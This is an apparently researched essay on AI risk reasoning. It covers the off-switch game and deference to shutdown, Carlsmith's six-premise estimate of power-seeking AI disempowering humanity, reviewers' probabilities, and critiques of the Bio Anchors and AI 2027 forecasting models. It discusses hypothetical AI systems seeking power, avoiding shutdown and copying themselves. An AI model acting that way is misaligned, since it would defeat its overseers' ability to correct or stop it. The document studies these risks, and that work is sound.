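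The off-switch game has three moves and one unknown quantity, and its main result takes one line of arithmetic. Ofer Givoli had to learn about 20 definitions before he could object to the power-seeking theorems, whereas Neth could object to the off-switch game by changing the range of values in Russell's own example. Neth thanks an audience at a workshop held by Russell's research centre for discussing the criticism. MIRI's original objection was harder to follow. The Arbital article presents it as one more option for the AI but surrounds it with a lot of notation, and Alexander struggled with it for a long time before reducing it to a short dialogue about paperclips.

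Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also claimed little more than they had proved. They said they believed the main insight would hold in more complicated settings, but they named the extra source of information that could undermine it. Russell made a bolder claim in a 2019 book, where he treated the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI. Neth directed much of his criticism at that phrase.

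The game was less useful for persuading anyone. Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about as much at the end of their exchange as at the start, though readers could see what would have to be true for each to be right.

### What the game leaves out

All of these models assume an AI that assigns a probability to each thing people might want, or at least has clear preferences. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Alexander similarly argues that training has no natural place for an engineer to put uncertainty about goals. Russell replied that this is a problem only for systems based on deep learning, and that future AI might combine them with parts people can program directly. That may happen, but it doesn't help predict what current language models will do.

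A language model can write that it isn't sure what the user wants, but this doesn't show that anything inside it works like the 0.6 in the example, or that the number would change when someone reached for the switch. The model might also let people switch it off for a reason other than uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that training a model with rewards for deference and penalties for avoiding shutdown could make deference a stable habit.

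A model that accepts shutdown out of habit might obey a toddler, while the robot in the off-switch game would not. Researchers can't distinguish the two by testing whether models accept shutdown after clear instructions. They could instead tell a model that the person at the switch is often wrong and see whether it starts to ignore that person.

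## Do step-by-step probabilities show where people disagree?

People can argue about theorems and games without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Carlsmith estimated 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, and a critic can dispute each probability separately.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Its premises describe what happens by 2070.

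| Premise | Probability | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
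| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The 65% for damage, for instance, applies only to a world where people have strong reasons to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to make. Thorstad restates the premises without these conditions to discuss them, but multiplying their probabilities in that form would be a mistake.

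Carlsmith put the chance that alignment would be difficult at only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before a system was widely used. He also gave disempowerment 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control.

He called the numbers unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He later raised his total to more than 10%, but his note gives only the new figure, so a critic can't tell from the note which premise he had changed his mind about.

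### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review the report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the reviews whose writers agreed to publication. Most reviewers gave their own probabilities. Soares began with a shorter version of the argument and also gave quick guesses for all six premises.

| | Timing | Incentives | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
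|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
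| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, mostly because of the answers on difficulty and disempowerment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, and Thorstad nearly agree about timing and give the same answer on catastrophe. Kokotajlo's probability is three times Thorstad's for damage and 4.5 times for incentives, but 190 times for disempowerment and 750 times for difficulty. The two men would do better to discuss why safe systems should be hard to build and whether people could recover from a failure than to have the usual argument about when advanced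 AI will arrive.

Step-by-step probabilities can also show that two people reached the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated about 2%. Wallace doubts that such systems will exist by 2070, but if they do and the next two premises hold, he expects serious damage. The engineer is almost sure they will exist but expects early accidents to prompt corrections. If someone built one tomorrow, Wallace's other numbers would imply a risk of about 17%, counting disempowerment as a catastrophe, while the engineer's would imply 2.5%.

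Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timing (80%), incentives (90%) and difficulty (58%), so they thought it twice as likely that all three would be true. But they gave only 25% for damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Those three multiply to 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 25%.

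The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith lowered his own confidence only a little, because the arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him and nobody knows how well superforecasters predict events decades away. He also regarded the catastrophe premise as largely a question of ethics, and skill at forecasting gives no special authority on whether a future run by machines would be bad.

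### Does a longer chain give a smaller answer?

Six steps that each have a 90% chance give a combined probability of 53%. At 60% each, the combined probability is below 5%. Someone who wants a small answer can therefore get one by adding steps and staying modestly uncertain about each. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump survived four stages, the same method gave him a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

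Yudkowsky thinks people who use step-by-step probabilities tend to make three mistakes. They forget that an outcome can come about by other routes. They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, even where the evidence supports them. Most importantly, they fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time they reached a later stage.

An invented example shows how much that last mistake can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case difficulty, damage and disempowerment each have an independent 90% chance of being true. If it is easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the three premises separately will give each 50% and get 12.5%. The correct answer is

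0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

A person who learned that the difficulty premise was true would have good reason to think that AI was hard to control, and should raise the probability of damage from 50% to 82%. If the damage then happened, they should put the probability of disempowerment at 89%. Someone can label a number "given the earlier premises" without having adjusted it this much.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the theorems about resources, points out that a person who is reasonably uncertain about each premise will drift towards a probability of 1 in 64 (about 1.5%) if the argument has six premises, and towards 1 in 8 (12.5%) if it has three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

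Carlsmith had already listed these biases in his report and tried to guard against them. An appendix condenses the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. In another version, he estimates how likely we are to avoid catastrophe and gets 95%. Soares replied that this last version didn't help, because it lists several ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which is enough. He wanted an argument in which survival also requires several things to go right. For example, survival might require having 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which would give us only a 22.5% chance of surviving.

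Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since even a mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem. He also argued that some events really do need many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks it takes a kind of taste to divide an argument into the number of steps it really has. That may be right, but a critic can't check that judgment by redoing the arithmetic.

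Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had accused of an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" use of the method, defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. His probabilities were conditional, though he had said so only in a footnote. He accepted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, but pointed out that businesses often estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and do much better that way than by guessing the total. Businesses can also check their estimates against sales figures, whereas nobody can check an estimate of the chance that the world will end in a similar way.

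The published numbers contain some evidence of the bias. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked directly. Both gaps could have other causes, since Kokotajlo may have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and the product of a group's medians need not equal its median overall estimate. Even a factor of five is small compared with the differences in the table.

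Soares's guesses for the same six premises still give 69%, so the length of the chain can't explain the gap between him and Carlsmith either. Soares is far more pessimistic about how people will respond to danger. He doubts that we will get a trillion-dollar warning, since he thinks few systems would be capable of that much damage but no more. If we did get one, he expects governments to fail to learn from it, as he thinks they failed to learn from COVID. Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but replied that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had led to a strong backlash against nuclear power. People can discuss those cases without probabilities, though the breakdown helped show that they matter.

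### When the order of events matters

All of these reviewers mainly disputed the numbers or the length of the chain. Froolow, who builds models in health economics, questioned a different structural assumption. In Carlsmith's model, each premise is like a weighted coin, and a catastrophe happens if all six land the wrong way. The model leaves out timing, so it can't account for whether researchers find a way to make AI safe before the catastrophe happens.

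Froolow turned the calculation into a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the alignment problem and an unrelated disaster such as an asteroid impact. Whichever happens first prevents the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coins give a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, equally likely to come after 10, 20 or 30 years. Suppose also that researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment in year 15, and otherwise never do. The solution would come too late to prevent a catastrophe in year 10, which has a 4% chance. The chance of a solution halves the remaining 8% to 4%, so the total risk falls to 8%, although the weights of the coins haven't changed.

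For the actual model, Froolow took probabilities and dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk and simulated the race thousands of times. The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. That change is small compared with the reviewers' disagreements, but it came from a single assumption left unstated in the coin model.

The new structure also has problems. Froolow assumed that researchers solve alignment completely and in one step, but acknowledged that it probably won't happen that way. Survey respondents may also have allowed for future safety research when they estimated the original steps, in which case the race counts some of that research's benefit twice. Still, critics can now argue about both assumptions.

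Froolow's larger complaint was that people who study AI risk check a model's numbers much more carefully than its structure. A systematic search of their forums found many ways of estimating parameters, including expert surveys and prediction markets, but only one fully specified model structure, Carlsmith's. Froolow had seen the same habit while teaching health economists to build models, and compared it to following a bad recipe more precisely. Health economics, though, has a stronger tradition of modellers criticising each other's structures than AI risk does.

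The reviews support this. Eli Lifland, for example, objected that the report focused on avoiding catastrophe instead of reaching a safe state, but he still gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's six steps. The format makes it easy for reviewers to give different probabilities but hard for them to argue that the steps themselves should change.

### Eight weeks of argument

People who find the premise they disagree about might move closer to agreement by discussing it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having 22 people who disagreed strongly work together for eight weeks (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

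The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, held video calls and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
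|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% may not have been due to the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why estimates moved so little.

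The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, as it must be if the person is consistent. The event is informative because the two estimates are far apart.

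One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so breaking them into more steps was unlikely to win the sceptics over. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

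Some apparent disagreements turned out to be small. The sceptics and the worried participants both put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery over the next thousand years, and the worried participants saw 40%. But the groups disagreed by four centuries about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried participants.

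*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast for and against worrying about AI, likewise traces the dispute mainly to different forecasts, causal models and ideas of intelligence, and less to different moral values. The superforecasters' 40% estimate for Carlsmith's last premise suggests that moral values still play some part.

### Should governments use the numbers?

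The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that governments may have to act on a threat like this before they have firm evidence. But governments also have to choose between speculative threats, and they sensibly don't spend much preparing for an alien invasion.

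Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a useful probability must be based on past cases or a strong theory. An insurer can price a policy from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no theory as strong as the laws of motion, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. We can't check how good anyone's judgement is about an event that could happen only once.

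This is a strong objection to using 5% as if it were an insurer's figure. Multiplying six guesses doesn't produce a measurement, and a government that imposed burdens on people because of the result should give them a better reason. It is a weaker objection to writing the guesses down. Carlsmith offered his numbers mainly because "significant risk" is even less informative. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, has similarly argued that published estimates give people a starting point, even if the experts and the superforecasters are both wrong. Someone much more worried than either group can then explain what both groups missed.

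Forecasters can also test themselves on nearer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

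The superforecasters' record of underestimating test scores is a reason to give less weight to their low numbers where those depend on slow progress. But the ones who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave timing a higher probability than he did. Their low total came from doubting that AI systems would do enormous damage and that people would fail to stop them, and the test score record is little evidence about either. The institute hopes that forecasting questions that resolve by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction.

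Its newer surveys ask about harms that could happen sooner. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters both thought that a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Many of the questions asked them to assume a particular speed of AI progress, which separates disagreements about speed from disagreements about danger. Wallace and the anonymous engineer would probably have given very different answers.

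A government can use a breakdown like this without trusting the overall probability. Several sceptics in the 2023 project found even their own estimates of the risk worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. Both groups said that evidence of AI systems copying themselves or avoiding shutdown would matter to them, so a government could pay for tests of these behaviours before anyone settles whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%.

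## Can outsiders correct published forecasting models?

Nobody will be able to check Carlsmith's 5% estimate for decades, but a forecast of when AI will reach a particular ability can be proved wrong much sooner. Two of the best-known forecasts of this kind, Cotra's 2020 model and the timeline model behind AI 2027, came with public code, so outsiders could look for mistakes before events exposed them.

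### Counting computations

Cotra's model of when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, as consequential as the industrial revolution, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how fast computing will get cheaper.
4. Estimate how much somebody will be willing to spend.

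The system becomes affordable in the year when the available money can buy enough computation.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody has built such a system. Cotra took several guesses, called anchors, from biology. Some start from the computation in a human brain, and one from all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution. Epoch AI explains that Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

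Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejected the whole approach. The dialogue opens in 1988, with an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec projecting human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that a brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine built on other principles would need. He also expected somebody to discover a new method that made the calculation irrelevant, and he thought Cotra's dates were too late. A reader who agreed with him could not express the objection by changing numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet, because Yudkowsky was disputing the first step of the calculation.

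### One wrong number

By 2026, Cotra's median forecast looked about twenty years too late. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Alexander relies on a comparison by John Crox, who checked a later version of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data.

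A simplified calculation shows why this number matters so much. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as the best system of 2020 used. (Effective computation is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.)

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
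| All corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

At Cotra's growth rate, a tenfold error in the first step would change the forecast by less than two years, whereas using the wrong rate of algorithmic progress changes it by nine years.

Cotra had warned readers that this input had received the least time of the four and that many people would want to change it. The figure came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra then used a slower rate, reasoning that progress would be harder on a transformative system than on a narrow test.

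Some outside critics came close to identifying the problem years before the retrospective. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted faster algorithmic progress and objected that the model used single values where it should have used ranges. Another reader later recalled putting their own numbers into the spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Outsiders could make these corrections because the model was public, but its official median stayed at 2050.

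### Enough freedom to fit any opinion

A commenter on Alexander's post offered the less flattering explanation that social pressure had perhaps more or less fixed the answer in advance. If the algorithm number had been higher, the forecasters might have changed another number to keep the date respectable. The commenter was suggesting the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not deceit.

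Cotra notes that the model's results were close to her overall view at the time. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, mostly because of thinking and talking to people, and less because of events. According to one commenter, that update involved about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable person could therefore have reached an earlier date in several ways.

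Alexander answered that Cotra had found only one usable study of algorithmic progress and had got nearly everything else right, which left little room for bias. This is a good defence of the estimate of algorithmic progress, which made the forecast wrong. Even if progress had continued at the study's rate without slowing, closing the gap in the table would have taken about 18 years.

The freedom to change inputs still makes the model hard to grade. With corrected inputs, its later version forecasts transformative AI in 2030. Alexander says this matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, the corrected model will have been wrong too, and someone will be able to blame a different input.

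*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the Bio Anchors method failed, not just one of its numbers. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. The product of five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five. But this doesn't help if one guess is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. The essay compares averaging such anchors to an economist forecasting 2.5% growth while allowing for both the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens. Those extremes may cancel out, but including them would give a prime minister reason to question the 2.5% forecast.

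Alexander replies, in effect, that removing the strange anchors hardly changes the result. He is right about the arithmetic, but such a small change also means that the biology contributed much less to the forecast than you would expect from the model's name.

One reader of the same essay went further, retelling the story of a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making a chalk mark on it, then bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The reader argued that an institution can easily commission 169 pages of equations, but that the valuable part is tacit knowledge that would never fit in such a report. Yudkowsky's dates have held up better than Cotra's so far, so this argument deserves some weight. However, Crox could find Cotra's mistake because it was written down as a number, whereas nobody can find a mistake in a tacit judgment this way until the outcome is known.

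### A curve that reaches infinity

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and what governments do determines whether it kills everyone. They invited readers to argue with the scenario and planned to award prizes for the best alternatives. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

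Five research supplements accompanied the story. The one on timelines, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two methods uses METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

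The forecasters then had to choose a growth curve. They gave about 40% of the probability to an ordinary exponential, in which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They gave another 40% or so to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months.

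As *n* grows, 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The effect is easy to see if we count 2,000 working hours to a year and leave out any help AI gives to research.

| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed to reach ten years | Months on the exponential | Months on the superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 | 37 |
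| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 | 45 |

A system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can't do anything a person would call a task. Yet on the second curve, it becomes a superhuman coder only eight months later than a system with a 15-minute horizon.

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 discovered that the starting horizon made almost no difference in many of the simulation's runs, although it was one of the forecast's few links to measured data. When the user changed it in the public code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median arrival of 2035, and its most likely date was the middle of 2026.

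The test inspired titotal, a computational physicist who said they had no expertise in AI, to look more closely. The code was only about 300 lines long. In June 2025, after weeks of spare-time work and correspondence with the forecasters, titotal published a critique almost as long as the original write-up.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and accepted several of the criticisms.

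| What titotal found | What the forecasters did |
|---|---|
| The 10% reduction was the same in every run, though the result depended heavily on it | Lifland's next version, largely finished before the critique appeared, let it vary |
| One argument for the steeper curve, that companies now release models sooner after training them, actually pointed the other way | They dropped the argument |
| A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the forecast did not come from the model | They agreed and apologised |
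| The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, but the code used dates that the forecasters had typed in | They promised to explain this and considered dropping the test |
| The "exponential" case also sped up over time, because the code assumed that AI would help with research | They promised to make this clear |

The critic also made mistakes. In the fourth case, titotal first said the write-up omitted the typed-in dates, then found them in one of its tables, apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood".

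One of titotal's best tests was to run the model backwards. It implied that AI was already making progress 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was between 3% and 30%. A reader can notice this mismatch without knowing how language models work.

The main disagreement, over the shape of the curve, remained. Another formula with the same number of adjustable values fitted METR's 11 data points just as well. By 2030 the forecasters' type of curve reached an infinite horizon, while titotal's reached a few months. Weitzman's damage function had caused the same problem in climate economics.

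Lifland defended the steeper curve with the intuition that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal replied that on this curve AI would improve from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could possibly change in so short a time. Both arguments are reasonable, and there wasn't enough data to decide between them. METR itself had declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

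Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their median significantly. Lifland later amended this to say that changes made because of the critique might move it significantly. A reader in the same discussion had also raised the issue of intuitive judgement, which the forecasters addressed in a notice they added in December 2025. The reader complained that the technical details looked like free choices tuned to match the forecasters' intuitions. The reader still gave those intuitions some weight because the forecasters had good records, but considered them a completely different kind of evidence from a trend.

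### Would peer review have caught it?

In 2023, Tyler Cowen asked for a model whose assumptions people could inspect. He later took titotal's critique as support for putting such work through traditional peer review. Oliver Habryka, who was involved in AI 2027, argued that it had gone through the most intense review he had seen for any big writing project, with dozens and perhaps hundreds of people commenting on many drafts.

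One of the forecasters on the team said that almost none of the scenario's reviewers seemed to have looked at the timelines model, which had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team did ask some professional forecasters to examine the model, but mainly wanted their numbers, and none of them raised titotal's objections. Froolow had complained about this habit of checking a model's inputs but not its structure.

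A journal reviewer might have asked where the 10% came from, or might have missed the problem, as the reviewers of Lucas's 2009 paper missed his faulty proof. Public review worked here because the code was short and a stranger, titotal, was willing to spend weeks on it. This kind of review is inexpensive but unreliable, since most models never attract such a critic. It also came more than two months after publication, when the graph had already spread, whereas a journal would at least have required answers before publishing.

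Habryka thought critics should argue with the scenario instead of the timelines model, which he saw as a sanity check that had hardly influenced the scenario. Kokotajlo said the model had more influence than that. He had chosen 2027 because it was his median when the project began, based partly on a crude early version of the model. Later modelling moved his median to 2028 before publication, but rewriting the scenario would have taken a lot of work and changed none of its implications. A footnote mentioned that the authors' medians were later than 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues added a more prominent note in November 2025.

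One person reported that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the model hadn't generated the story. The charts gave the date an authority that its defenders stopped claiming once somebody examined the code. In this respect, the episode resembles Pfleiderer's account of chameleon models.

### The least bad model

More broadly, Lifland defended the model as the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed people where the forecast came from and gave them something to criticise and improve. He and Kokotajlo challenged others to do better. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* had similarly defended Cotra's model as the best available way to make a best guess.

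A reader replied that a forecast isn't good just because it is better than the others. If every available map of a minefield is a guess, using the best one may still be worse than knowing that you have no map. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* had faced this choice in 2015, when an employer wanted a forecast of the size of the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter persuaded the employer not to publish a number, and instead wrote about the possible paths and how to respond to each.

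titotal gave similar advice, recommending plans that would work however AI turns out and warning against basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". This is sensible when such plans exist. But somebody deciding whether to start a seven-year medical degree has to act on some view of the next seven years, and ignoring every forecast usually means assuming that things will stay as they are. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes this point about the people who dismissed Cotra's model. They were right that it was unreliable, but many of them concluded that there was nothing to worry about, and the error turned out to be in the other direction. He recommends treating such forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

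A flawed model can be useful in this way if people know how flawed it is. The forecasters could easily have told them at the start. Lifland candidly said he hesitated over a disclaimer because it might lead people outside the forecasters' own circle to dismiss the model as useless.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model and begun grading its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

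titotal's complaint about the graph turned out to matter for the grading. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the real model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the mistaken graph. Anyone who had saved the graph would conclude that the forecast was failing on this measure, while anyone who ran the code would conclude that it was doing well.

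The project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. It now mostly predicts when there will be an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, partly because horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

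The August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also conceded much of what titotal had said about the method. It says time horizons have "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and because people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assume the extra speed, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a constant rate.

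Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because it drew on other evidence too.

A critic can check this in a minute and see what to dispute. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought selection effects made those figures too low. Starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029, and 1.04 gives spring 2030. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4, which gives September 2027. This model is better for outsiders than the original because it has one simple curve and the argument is about something researchers can measure.

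In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI alone would be speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that it already was, which put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027.

They responded by rerunning the old model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's figure. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone than the automated coder, was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

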